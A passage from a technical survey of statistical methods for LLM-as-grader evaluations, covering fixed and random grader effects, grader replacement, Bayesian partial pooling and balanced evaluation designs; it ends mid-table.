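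Treating a grader as fixed requires a precise description of it. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) defines a grader as a combination of six things: the model checkpoint, the chat template, the rubric, the decoding settings, the parser that extracts the verdict, and the serving software. A change to any of them creates a new grader. The paper's randomization tests accordingly apply to fixed items and named configurations, and support no claim about a model family or a population of tasks. (Analysts also use fixed effects to guard against confounding, but that is a separate argument, for cases where models met different conditions.)

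### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) name the two estimands for test items in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential questions similar to those.

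Two models can differ clearly on benchmark accuracy but not on generalized accuracy. In an invented example, two models answer the same 200 questions, and each model's answer to a given question is the same on every run.

| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 116 | 28 |
| Model A wrong | 20 | 36 |

Model A answered 144 of the 200 questions correctly (72%), and model B answered 136 (68%). On benchmark accuracy, model A leads by exactly four points, with no uncertainty, because another run would produce the same table. For generalized accuracy, the 200 questions are a sample, and the lead comes from 28 questions that only model A got right against 20 that only model B got right. The standard error of the difference is about 3.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from about -3 to 11 points. Another 200 questions of the same kind could well put model B ahead.

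Real models vary from run to run. Let $p_i$ be the probability that a model answers item $i$ correctly, and let the evaluator run each of $n$ items $r$ times. The variance of the model's average score is then

$$\text{fixed items: } \frac{\overline{p_i(1-p_i)}}{nr} \qquad\qquad \text{random items: } \frac{\sigma_p^2}{n} + \frac{E[p(1-p)]}{nr}$$

Here $\sigma_p^2$ is the variance of the success probabilities across items. More runs per item can make the interval for benchmark accuracy as narrow as the evaluator likes. They also narrow the interval for generalized accuracy, but not below the limit set by $\sigma_p^2/n$, which can be lowered only by adding items.

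Keller and colleagues tested 22 frontier models on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in several languages). NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, compares the methods on GPQA-Diamond. The usual method divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. For benchmark accuracy, this gave much wider intervals than necessary, because it counts differences between questions as sampling noise. For generalized accuracy it was valid, but a generalized linear mixed model gave narrower intervals. That model is a version of the logistic model described earlier, with question difficulty as a random effect, and it needs more assumptions about the data. The methods produced similar point estimates, so the main practical difference was in the uncertainty. NIST notes that some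 pairs of models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

How much the choice matters depends on the items. A set of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables of penguins and one on whether arguments are logically valid. On the penguin task, the models answered repeated questions more consistently, but their accuracy varied more between questions. With one run per question and the same number of questions, the interval for generalized accuracy would be about as wide on both tasks, because the averages are equal. The interval for benchmark accuracy would be narrower on the penguin task, because more of the variation there is between questions.

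NIST asks evaluators to say which estimand they are using, but doesn't say they should always prefer one. It considers generalized accuracy reasonable when they want to make broader statements about a model, as they often do. Its evidence concerns questions, not graders, because these three benchmarks have answer keys. The same distinction applies to a grader, but the NIST results don't show how large the gap between the two estimands would be in that case.

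Messing shows how this choice can affect a leaderboard, using Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on 89 command-line tasks. The leaderboard's intervals include only the variation between repeated runs, and they separate 4 of the 16 neighbouring pairs among 17 models. Messing treats the tasks and the harness as random, and his intervals overlap for all 16 pairs. He estimates that the model-by-harness interaction has a standard deviation of 3.5 points. With one randomly drawn harness, that term alone would give the difference between two models a 95% margin of error of nearly ten points. The ranking he examined uses one harness, Terminus 2, for every model. Its four separations can be correct for these tasks in this harness even though none is established for harnesses in general.

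### Intervals for a fixed benchmark

*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) explains when to target a benchmark's fixed set of problems and when to target a wider population of problems. The fixed set is the right target for reporting performance on a published benchmark, comparing two models on the same problems or auditing a fixed collection such as an item bank. A repeat would use the same problems, so the differences in difficulty between them are not sampling noise. The wider population is the right target when the problems stand in for a range of tasks. For example, the question of whether reinforcement learning narrows what a model can solve usually calls for the wider population, because it concerns a training method and not a list of problems.

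Ye then proves that, for several standard methods, an interval designed for the population remains valid for the fixed benchmark but is wider than it needs to be. A model that always solves half of 1,000 problems and never solves the other half scores 50% on every repetition, so its score on the fixed benchmark has no sampling error. A method that assumes new problems each time would still report a margin of error of about three points.

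Many models come close to this pattern, because they solve most problems either nearly always or nearly never. Ye fitted a distribution of success probabilities to published data with many runs per problem, and considered how often a model would solve each problem in 128 runs. The true sampling variance for the fixed benchmark was typically about 6% of the variance that the population methods assume, so the main part of the margin would be only about a quarter as wide. Ye also cites a simpler case, in which Zhou and colleagues examined repeated runs of coding problems. An interval that pooled all runs as if they were independent was about twice as wide as it should be for the fixed problems and about half as wide as it should be for new ones.

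An evaluator who uses a valid population interval for a claim about a fixed benchmark will miss some real differences on that benchmark. If they instead use a fixed-benchmark interval for a population claim, they will report differences that may not hold on other problems. The population interval is therefore the safer default when the reader's purpose is unknown, but it is a poor choice for a developer checking for regressions.

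Treating the items as fixed can also produce a poor interval. A common shortcut takes each problem's observed success rate as its true rate and resamples the problems. For the quantities Ye studied, such as the share of problems that a model can solve at least half the time, this method fell short of its stated coverage in 41 of 135 simulated settings. Ye's method kept its coverage throughout, but on real data with up to 128 runs per problem, its intervals were wider than those of an established method with weaker guarantees.

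Evaluators also do better if they choose the target before calculating the interval. In simulations with 1,000 problems and 128 runs of each, Ye's interval for the fixed target had a median width of 6.0 percentage points. Widening it afterwards to cover new problems increased the median width to 15.1 points, compared with 11.1 for the best comparable method that targeted the population from the start.

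### Messing's mixed choice

Messing treats graders, but not items or templates, as fixed effects, partly because researchers select graders deliberately. This does not distinguish graders from items or templates, because researchers usually select those deliberately too. For example, people who write a safety benchmark choose its requests to cover particular hazards. His other reason is that researchers do not usually want to generalize to a population of graders. That does distinguish graders, but only for researchers who do not want to generalize in this way.

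His intervals nevertheless include a term for variation among graders, so they cover a fixed panel's true value 99 to 100% of the time. Under a normal distribution, an interval with 99% coverage is about 1.3 times as wide as it should be.

The same interval can be too narrow for graders in general. Messing's formula multiplies the standard error by 1.96, which is correct when the variance is known, but he has to estimate the variance among graders from only three of them. His formula also divides their squared deviations by three, whereas the usual estimate of a population variance divides by two. If the graders were a random sample from a normal population, and differences in their strictness were the only source of error, the interval would contain the population average only about 75% of the time. Its 95% label is therefore not exact for either a fixed panel or a population of graders.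 A researcher can correct the interval by dropping the grader term for a fixed panel or by using a larger multiplier for a population.

### What a handful of graders can reveal about the rest

A random-effects analysis has to estimate how much graders vary, and most panels are small. Suppose $k$ graders each estimate the gap between two models. If their estimates come from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ and have sample standard deviation $s$, then $(k-1)s^2/\sigma^2$ has a chi-squared distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom, which gives a confidence interval for $\sigma$.

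The table shows the results. The last column assumes that $s$ is two percentage points and ignores the noise from items and repeated runs.

| Graders | True standard deviation, as a multiple of the estimate (95% interval) | 95% margin on the average gap across all graders, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 to 32 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.5 to 6.3 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 0.6 to 2.5 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 0.7 to 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 30 | 0.8 to 1.3 | 0.7 |

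With three graders and an estimate of two points, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 1 to nearly 13 points. The choice of grader would rarely matter at the lower end but would decide most close comparisons at the upper end. An evaluator with three graders therefore knows little about the population that the random-effects analysis describes. She could add outside information about the usual size of grader effects, for example through a Bayesian prior, but the result would then depend partly on that information.

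Testing more systems improves the estimate of how much the system-by-grader interaction varies. A crossed evaluation of 42 systems with three graders has 82 degrees of freedom for this interaction, enough to estimate its standard deviation to within about 20% if the interactions are independent and equally variable for every system. But the estimate still comes from only three graders. If they happen to be unusually similar to one another, testing more systems will not reveal that.

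### Whether graders are a random sample

The calculation assumes that graders are independent draws from a population, but evaluators usually pick a few well-known models. Anand says his six current-generation graders don't meet this assumption. They come from two companies, with three levels of capability from each. If graders differ by company, the sample size for that difference is two, not six.

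Anand's results with open-weight graders suggest that such differences are substantial. Graders from different model families disagreed 2.17 times as much as graders from the same family, after adjusting for how much of the scale each grader used, and 2.92 times as much without that adjustment. Yet mixing families did not reduce the number of graders he needed for a reliable ranking.

Some differences between graders are also predictable. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had models from four open-weight families compare responses from all four. A simple measure of favouritism mostly reflected which family wrote better responses, so they held the responding family constant and compared its results under different graders. All four families did better with a grader from their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Changing the mix of graders altered 18.5%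 of pairwise outcomes relative to a balanced panel. A fixed effect for whether the grader and model are from the same family would estimate this own-family advantage directly, whereas an analysis that treats the graders as exchangeable would count it as random variation.

Graders from different model families can still make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine graders from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using items with 100 human annotations each. The graders' errors were so similar that the panel was equivalent to only 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes. On one dataset, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%.

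*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) put the value of ten open-weight graders at 3.51 independent ones. Its preregistered prediction was that errors would be more closely correlated within a model family or prompt style than across them, but family, prompt style and training seed did not account for the shared errors. The standard formula for $k$ equally correlated votes is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

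where $\rho$ is the average correlation between two graders' errors. On this formula, 3.51 out of ten corresponds to a correlation of about 0.21. Even an unlimited number of graders with that correlation would be worth fewer than five independent ones.

Shared mistakes are a problem whether the analyst treats the graders as fixed or random. Clustering by company and predictable favouritism are problems for random effects in particular, because they break the assumption that graders are independent, exchangeable draws. An interval for the average verdict of a named panel avoids both of these problems, since it makes no claim about other graders.

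### How the list of acceptable graders changes the result

The conclusion of a random-effects analysis can depend on which graders are considered acceptable. Anand's panel of nine included an older model, as well as the weak grader and the duplicate mentioned earlier. The table shows the single-grader ceilings and the numbers of graders needed for a coefficient of 0.8, both for all nine graders and for the six current models.

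| Item set | Ceiling, nine graders | Ceiling, six current graders | Graders needed, nine-grader universe | Graders needed, six-grader universe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| Anand's screened set | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |

On MT-Bench, a reader who would accept any of the nine needs 25 graders, and one who would accept only current models needs five. Both figures come from the same responses and items. Anand concludes that a reliability figure without a stated universe is undetermined. A defender of fixed effects can add that random effects still leave the evaluator discretion, because she chooses which graders count instead of which grader to report. But with random effects she can state the universe openly, and readers who disagree can recalculate the result for another.

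The grading instructions matter about as much as the graders do. On matched data from eight graders, replacing Anand's general rubric with MT-Bench's own template, scale and reference answers raised the benchmark's ceiling from 0.623 to 0.798. When he instead asked four graders which of two responses was better, the ceiling rose to 0.986. That estimate used only 11 systems, but even the lower end of its interval was 0.934. With so little interaction between system and grader, a comparison of two systems would come out nearly the same whether the analyst treated the grader as fixed or random. In the paired format, however, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first, so an evaluator would have to run every comparison in both orders.

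### When the grader is replaced

Critics of the fixed view reply that a ranking from one grader supports no conclusion about the next grader, and that graders get replaced. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, say that automated pipelines eventually replace their grader, though they do not count how often. They gave the same machine-learning research proposals and instructions to an old and a new version of each of three graders, and recorded how many proposals in the top 30% differed between versions.

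| Grader replaced | Change in the top 30% | Other effect of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 37% | More lenient by about a third of a standard deviation |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 39% | No clear overall shift in strictness |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 59% | Gave 93% of proposals the same score |

Picking a new top 30% at random would change about 70% of it. The Mistral replacement therefore preserved little of the old selection. The new Mistral version still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal, so a reader who checked the explanations could have missed the fault in the scores. The other two replacements separated sound proposals from flawed ones better than their predecessors did, but still changed more than a third of the selection.

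These numbers probably overstate the risk to a model leaderboard. Zhang and Yang ranked individual proposals, whereas a model's position comes from an average over hundreds of responses, which removes much of the noise. Some of the turnover would also have occurred if they had run the same version twice, because the graders sampled their answers at random. *Omni-Persona* (2026), a benchmark of how well models tailor answers to a user, is closer to the leaderboard case. It graded 11 models with GPT-5.4-mini and again with GPT-5.6-sol. The newer grader gave most models lower scores on questions that had an answer. The two graders ranked the models in nearly the same order on one measure (rank correlation 0.91) but in a considerably different order on another (0.66).

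Upgrading a grader doesn't always improve it. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared eight graders with human labels on four datasets. Moving from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up brought a robust gain on two of the datasets. None of nine comparisons between successive MiniMax releases showed a significant difference, and no grader was best on all four datasets. Yang and colleagues argue that when a model's score changes after a change of grader, the grader's accuracy alone cannot explain why. The new grader might be more capable, have a different bias or fail on different items.

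A benchmark operator who takes the fixed view can answer much of this criticism by treating a new grader as a new instrument. She would give the benchmark a new version number and have the new grader regrade the stored responses of every earlier model, so that the same grader had scored every model on the new list. Adjusting the old scores with a formula would be less work but may not be accurate enough. Zhang and Yang found that a single conversion from old to new scores could correct the average but accounted for less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores changed. They suggest an audit of about 200 gradings before the change. If only the average has moved, the operator can recalibrate. If the order has changed, she should regrade everything, and if the new grader barely distinguishes between responses, she should not use it.

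Version numbers keep the record accurate but do not help someone who must choose a model now. A hospital that buys a chatbot this year cannot use next year's grader, and its patients will not judge the answers the way this year's grader did. If the grader is a commercial model and its provider later withdraws it, nobody will be able to repeat the measurement.

### A fixed-panel interval with a sensitivity range

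An evaluator can report the fixed result and also show how much it depends on the grader. Messing recommends that evaluators who do not average over several graders, temperatures or scoring methods report sensitivity to these choices alongside the main estimate. The report would contain an interval for the named panel and each grader's separate result.

Suppose three graders mark two models' responses to 400 items and rate the first model safer by eight, five and two percentage points, an average gap of five points. If items are random, graders are fixed and item variation is the same as in the earlier invented benchmark, the 95% interval for the average gap is about 0.8 to 9.2 points. The whole interval is above zero, so the first model is safer according to this panel. The sensitivity range is two to eight points, so all three graders rank the models in the same order.

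Treating the graders as random gives a much weaker result. The three graders' figures have a standard deviation of three points, which gives an interval from about -2.5 to 12.5 points before adding the uncertainty from items. Their agreement on the order is also not strong evidence about other graders, because all three would agree a quarter of the time if each chose the order by tossing a coin.

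A sensitivity range is not a confidence interval. If a fourth grader is exchangeable with the first three, its result is equally likely to be the lowest, second, third or highest of the four, so it will fall outside the range of the other three half the time. For a panel of $k$ graders, the probability that a new grader's result falls outside the range is $2/(k+1)$, whatever the shape of the distribution. This is 20% for nine graders, and it takes 39 to bring it down to 5%.

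The range also depends on which graders are on the panel. Graders from one company may give a misleadingly narrow range, and a deliberately weak grader may give a wider range than any realistic choice of graders would. An evaluator can check whether a single grader is driving the result by leaving out each in turn. When Messing did this with his AILuminate data, the terms involving graders made up 68 to 83% of the variance, compared with 73% for the full panel, so no one grader was responsible for the result. If a benchmark is about to change its grader, the most useful addition to the panel is the intended replacement, because its marks show whether the published order will change.

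## The case for partial pooling: Bayesian hierarchical models of evaluation data

Supporters of random effects and supporters of fixed effects both decide in advance how to treat a grader or a template. Supporters of partial pooling prefer to base part of that decision on the data. They assume that the graders on a panel are related but not identical, and they estimate how much the graders differ. Each grader's estimate moves towards the panel's average if the graders turn out to be similar, and stays close to that grader's own results if they differ a lot.

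In an invented example, three graders each mark 200 comparable responses and find 12, 20 and 34 of them unsafe. The table gives the best estimate of each grader's unsafe share for several values of $\sigma_G$, the standard deviation of grader strictness on the log-odds scale explained below.

| Assumed $\sigma_G$ | Grader P | Grader Q | Grader R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.0% | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| 0.1 | 10.2% | 10.8% | 12.0% |
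| 0.2 | 8.8% | 10.5% | 13.7% |
| 0.5 | 6.9% | 10.1% | 16.0% |
| 5 | 6.0% | 10.0% | 17.0% |

Setting $\sigma_G$ to zero leaves grader differences out of the analysis. Raising it to 5 reproduces the raw shares, as would giving every grader a separate fixed effect. A random-effects analysis estimates $\sigma_G$ from the data and gives a result between these two. Fixed and random effects can therefore be seen as settings on one scale, and the analyst should estimate the setting from the data and a stated prior.

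### A logistic model for pass/fail grades

The full model takes four steps to write down. First, each response has a probability $p$ of being marked unsafe, and the grade is a single draw with that probability. Second, the log-odds of $p$ are a sum of the same terms as before:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \mu + M_m + I_i + T_t + G_g + B_b + (MI)_{mi} + (MT)_{mt} + (MG)_{mg} + (MB)_{mb}$$

Log-odds can take any value, so the sum never produces a probability below 0 or above 1. An unsafe share of 6% has log-odds of about -2.75. A grader whose effect is 0.5 raises that share to 9.5%, and raises another model's share from 12% to 18.4%. The order of the two models stays the same, but the gap between them grows from 6 to almost 9 percentage points. An analyst working in percentage points would record this as an interaction between grader and model, although the equation contains none.

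Third, each family of effects gets a normal distribution with its own standard deviation:

$$G_g \sim \text{Normal}(0, \sigma_G), \qquad (MG)_{mg} \sim \text{Normal}(0, \sigma_{MG}), \qquad \ldots$$

Fourth, the analyst states a prior (a probability distribution set before seeing the data) for the overall average and for each standard deviation. A common choice for a standard deviation is the half-normal, the positive half of a normal curve centered at zero. The generalized linear mixed model that NIST used for question difficulty is related to this one but smaller.

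Software then combines the priors with the grades and produces several thousand draws from the posterior distribution, each a set of plausible values for all the terms. If $M_1$ is lower than $M_2$ in 93% of the draws, the probability that model 1 is safer is 93%, given the data and the priors. The 95% credible interval for any quantity spans the middle 95% of its draws.

With partial pooling, the analyst still has to decide whether a repeat of the evaluation would use the same graders or new ones, but a single fit can provide estimates for both cases. For a named panel of graders, the gap between two models on the log-odds scale is $M_1 - M_2$ plus the difference between their average interactions with those graders. For graders in general, the gap is just $M_1 - M_2$, and its interval is wider because the panel is only a sample of graders. To predict the verdict of one future grader, the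 analyst adds a new draw from the distribution of interactions for each model.

### Choosing a prior when there are three graders

One argument for priors is that conventional mixed-model software, which does not use them, often estimates a between-group standard deviation of exactly zero when there are few groups. If the true standard deviation among three graders equals the standard error of each grader's own estimate, the usual method (restricted maximum likelihood) will return zero about 39% of the time, and the analyst will conclude that the choice of grader does not matter. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of how well AI systems mark short answers, refitted its most demanding model with Bayesian methods partly to avoid overconfidence from such estimates.

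With only three graders, the prior strongly influences the estimate, and an evaluator can find out how strongly by changing it. The three graders in the previous section rated one model safer than another by eight, five and two percentage points. The table shows what these gaps imply about graders in general under different half-normal priors on how much the gap varies across graders, ignoring noise from items.

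| Scale of the prior, in points | 95% interval for the average gap | Probability that the first model is safer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 to 7.4 | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 1.6 to 8.4 | 99.5% |
| 5 | -0.5 to 10.5 | 97% |
| 10 | -2.8 to 12.8 | 94% |
| Unlimited | -26 to 36 | 86% |

The evaluator can report a difference at the 95% level with a scale of 2 but not with a scale of 5. The probability that the first model is safer changes less than the interval does, but it still ranges from near certainty to 86%. The unlimited prior is less neutral than it may look. Under it, a spread of 50 points is no less plausible than a spread of 5, which few evaluators would believe about a panel of competent graders.

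Three graders are too few to show which row of the table to use, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere, ideally from a crossed pilot with more graders on a similar benchmark. Without a pilot, the evaluator should publish the whole table and say that the claim about other graders depends on the prior. The claim about these three graders depends on the prior much less, because the average gap across them is about five points under every prior.

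### HiBayES

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has released a software package for this kind of analysis. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) organises results in levels, with repeated attempts inside items, items inside subdomains such as a particular coding benchmark, and subdomains inside domains such as coding. The effects at each level follow a normal distribution around the level above, so a model's low score on one reasoning benchmark slightly lowers the estimates for its other reasoning benchmarks. The package is intended for evaluations that have little data, sometimes fewer than 20 observations, because a single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars to run.

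The first of Luettgau and colleagues' three examples scored Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. HiBayES estimated its accuracy at 47% on coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% on reasoning (83% to 85%). The overall HiBayES estimate was midway between the two, as a simple average of the domain scores would have been. Pooling all the answers would give about 78%, mainly because there were more reasoning questions. Luettgau and colleagues treat the pooled figure as an overestimate, but the two overall figures measure different things, since pooling weights every question equally and HiBayES weights every domain equally.

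They also report that conventional error bars were much narrower than the Bayesian intervals and could lead to overconfidence, but they compared conventional standard errors with 95% Bayesian intervals. Ordinary 95% intervals for the same sample sizes run from about 44% to 50% on coding and from 83% to 85% on reasoning, which match the Bayesian intervals almost exactly.

The second example compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks of 257 to 3,498 questions. Ordinary t-tests and the HiBayES intervals both showed GPT-4o ahead on the same two, a coding set and a set of yes/no questions. With that many questions, each benchmark's own data largely determine its estimate, so pooling changes the estimates little. The statistical model also has no item term, so it does not use the fact that both AI models answered the same questions.

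The priors were strong, which is easy to miss because these datasets are so large. For the spread among domains, Luettgau and colleagues used a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1 on the log-odds scale. It puts 95% of its probability below 0.2, or about five percentage points for scores near 50%. The actual gap between coding and reasoning was 37 points, and thousands of answers were enough to override the prior. Three graders would not be enough, so an evaluator who used this prior for the model-by-grader interaction would largely be assuming that graders hardly disagree about models.

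Luettgau and colleagues answer the general complaint that priors are subjective by arguing that analysts state them openly, so others can criticise them. They recommend a prior predictive check, in which the analyst simulates scores from the priors alone and judges whether they look realistic. This check would probably have revealed a problem with the prior on domains, which makes a 37-point gap practically impossible.

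One of their rules for reading the output is unsafe for rankings. They conclude that two models perform equivalently if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. But a model with ten graded responses has a very wide interval, which could contain the narrow interval of a much better or worse model. An evaluator should instead calculate the posterior distribution of the difference between the models, and claim equivalence only if nearly all of it lies within a margin too small to matter.

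### Four ways to calculate uncertainty

The third example is closer to the conditions HiBayES was designed for. Luettgau and colleagues ran o1, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5-preview on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 agent tasks at three levels of difficulty, with ten attempts per task. They varied how much reasoning o1 and o3-mini did before answering. More reasoning helped o3-mini at every level and o1 on all but the hard tasks.

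*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), takes up the question of whether such estimates hold when data are scarce. It compares four methods on question-answering benchmarks and on an agent benchmark:

- a "naive" confidence interval, which takes no account of how the data are grouped;
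- an item-level bootstrap, which recalculates the result many times on items resampled from the data;
- a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups;
- a hierarchical Bayesian model.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes the cluster bootstrap for a set of texts by many writers. The analyst draws writers at random with replacement and keeps every text by each writer drawn. For an agent benchmark, the analyst could draw tasks instead and keep every repeated attempt at each task drawn.

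The ICML paper reports that methods that ignored grouping gave biased estimates, which could make models appear to differ when they did not. The cluster bootstrap accounted for grouping, but its estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data. The hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the bootstrap's.

This stability is useful to an evaluator who can do only a few runs, but it doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because a prior that pulls effects towards zero will steady an estimate whether or not the true effect is near zero. A more informative test is whether a method's intervals keep their stated coverage when data are scarce and the prior is somewhat wrong. The paper's models are also part of the HiBayES package, so the paper's results are not an independent test of the Institute's method.

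Separate evidence suggests that the bootstrap is unreliable with small samples. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), basic bootstrap intervals for pass/fail scores contained the true value 63% of the time with a sample of 15 and 89% of the time with a sample of 100. On data from real evaluations, the figures were 83% and about 95%. For scores on a rating scale, coverage was 91% with a sample of 15. The bootstrap is thus less reliable for pass/fail safety grades than for rating-scale scores, though these results don't establish that a hierarchical model would do better.

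### Items that are safe for every model

The logistic model above assumes that item effects follow a normal distribution. Safety benchmarks often break this assumption, because most of their items never elicit an unsafe response from any model.

Suppose a model never responds unsafely on 900 of 1,000 items and responds unsafely half the time on the other 100. A normal distribution of item log-odds can match both the overall unsafe share of 5% and the large safe majority, but only with a very large standard deviation of about 7. That distribution implies that roughly 20 items would draw an unsafe response more than 90% of the time, but none do. The estimates for individual items, and any forecast for new ones, would be wrong even though the average was right.

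Luettgau and colleagues found a similar pattern on GAIA, where a model usually passed or failed a task on every attempt. They gave each task its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution, which can put much of its probability near 0 and 1. The resulting beta-binomial model scored better than a plain binomial one on WAIC, which estimates predictive accuracy on new data. For safety items, an analyst could instead use a mixture model with a separate class for items on which every model responds safely.

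The analyst can check any distribution by simulating grades from the fitted model and counting the items with no unsafe response. If the real benchmark has 900 such items and the simulations typically have 700, the distribution is wrong. This matters for close rankings because the order of the models then depends on a minority of items, the ones that a badly fitting distribution describes worst.

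### Estimating grader bias and the ranking together

Evaluators often check a grader against people first and rank the models afterwards. If they treat the grader as accurate when ranking, they leave out the uncertainty from the first step. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a second framework from the Institute, estimates the grader's bias and the difference between models in a single analysis.

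In their running example, a researcher and a language-model grader both score 100 responses from 1 to 10. The analysis assumes a continuous quality scale, which cutpoints divide into the ten scores. A response's position on that scale depends on who graded it and, in a fuller version, on which of two models wrote it. The grader variable is +1 for the language model and -1 for the human, so the difference in strictness is twice the variable's coefficient. The language-model grader is stricter than the human, and model A does better than model B after adjusting for that difference.

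The most important version for a ranking adds an interaction between grader and model, the $(MG)_{mg}$ term. A positive value for a grader and a model from the same company would suggest favouritism. All the examples use simulated data, so they show that the method can recover a bias built into the data, but not how large the bias is in real graders. The method also takes human scores as its standard, so it can't detect errors that people and language models share.

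When there are more graders, Dubois and colleagues nest each grader's effect within a type, human or automated. This partly answers the objection that graders are not exchangeable. The analyst no longer has to treat humans and language models as draws from one population, but still has to assume that the language models are similar to one another. She can also include the fixed effect for own-family grading discussed earlier and pool only the remaining differences. However, each refinement leaves fewer graders per group, which gives the prior more influence.

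Dubois and colleagues also offer a better test of equivalence than checking whether intervals overlap. The researcher sets a range of differences too small to matter and checks whether the whole credible interval for the difference falls inside it. A conventional range is -0.18 to 0.18 on the log-odds scale. If one model gives unsafe responses 6% of the time, this range treats rates between about 5.1% and 7.1% as equivalent, which may be too wide for a benchmark on severe harms.

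Hierarchical models can be fitted without Bayesian methods. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial*, a summary of the framework, acknowledges this but recommends the Bayesian approach because evaluation data are often noisy or limited.

### Borrowing information across many interactions

Partial pooling is easier to justify when there are many effects and little data on each. *DEPART*, the multilingual analysis described earlier, has hundreds of pairwise interactions between models, benchmarks and languages, and many combinations of language and benchmark have a single observation. It treats the interactions as random because separate fixed effects would fit the noise in the smallest cells, whereas random effects pull poorly measured interactions towards zero and leave well-measured ones mostly unchanged. It uses Bayesian methods partly because conventional mixed-model software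 often fails to converge on data this sparse.

On benchmarks of knowledge and understanding, differences between models accounted for 66.7% of the variance and the model-by-benchmark interaction for 13.6%. On reasoning benchmarks, the figures were 12.7% and 46.3%. A typical interaction on the reasoning benchmarks was 12 accuracy points, twice a model's typical difference from the average. An average score doesn't show this interaction, so *DEPART* advises against a single multilingual reasoning score.

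Partial pooling can also apply to slopes, which describe how strongly a condition affects each model. *DEPART* examined, for each language, how many pieces a model's tokenizer splits the average word into. Across all models, this number had no clear effect on reasoning scores. But when each model had its own slope, the slopes accounted for 12.1% of the variance, because some models lost accuracy in languages whose words were split into many pieces and others did not. As *DEPART* acknowledges, the prior shrinks these slopes heavily because there are only seven models. The paper also models accuracy with a normal distribution, which is a rough approximation near 0% and 100%.

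An earlier method borrowed information across templates to save money. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, introduced PromptEval in 2024. It estimates how one model would score under each of 100 templates without running every item in every template. In its simplest form, the probability of a correct answer depends on a template effect $\theta_t$ and an item difficulty $\beta_i$:

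$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_t - \beta_i)}}$$

All the templates share the same item difficulties, so a result in one template helps to predict results in the others. The estimated score for a template then combines real and predicted answers:

$$\hat S_t = \lambda_t \times (\text{average of observed answers}) + (1-\lambda_t) \times (\text{average of predicted answers})$$

Here $\lambda_t$ is the share of items that the model answered in that template. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, PromptEval accurately estimated the distribution of scores across 100 templates using only as many model answers as two ordinary evaluations. On a benchmark of 1,000 items, that would give each template about 20 real answers, covering 2% of the items, and the other 98% of its score would come from predictions.

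PromptEval uses maximum likelihood rather than priors, so it pools less than a full hierarchical model. An analyst fits it to each model separately, so the model-by-template interaction can take any value. But the equation has no interaction between template and item, so if a template makes a model less safe only on medical requests, the predictions will spread that effect over every topic. A safety ranking would benefit from showing the unsafe share under the worst few templates as well as the average, but the worst-template results are the most sensitive to prediction errors.

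Milletarì and Kundu (2026) apply a similar hierarchy to agents in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. They group results into scenarios, instances of each scenario and repeated samples of each instance, to separate execution noise (variation between attempts at the same task) from differences between tasks.

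## The case for removing condition effects by design

Random effects, fixed effects and partial pooling are ways of analysing an evaluation that has already taken place. A fourth approach is to change how the evaluation is run. Evaluators choose which grader marks each response and which prompt template is used for each item, so they can balance or randomise these choices and leave little for a statistical model to correct.

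One argument for removing grader effects by design is that they change from one benchmark to another, which makes them hard to correct afterwards. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient of five graders on MT-Bench but one of the harshest on MindEval, a benchmark of mental health support. A correction estimated on MT-Bench would have moved the scores it gave on MindEval in the wrong direction. A balanced design cancels such differences without having to estimate them.

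### Four layouts

Suppose an evaluator has 300 items and three graders, P, Q and R. The table shows who marks a model's response to the first four items under each design. Every model gets the same layout.

| Design | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Gradings per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
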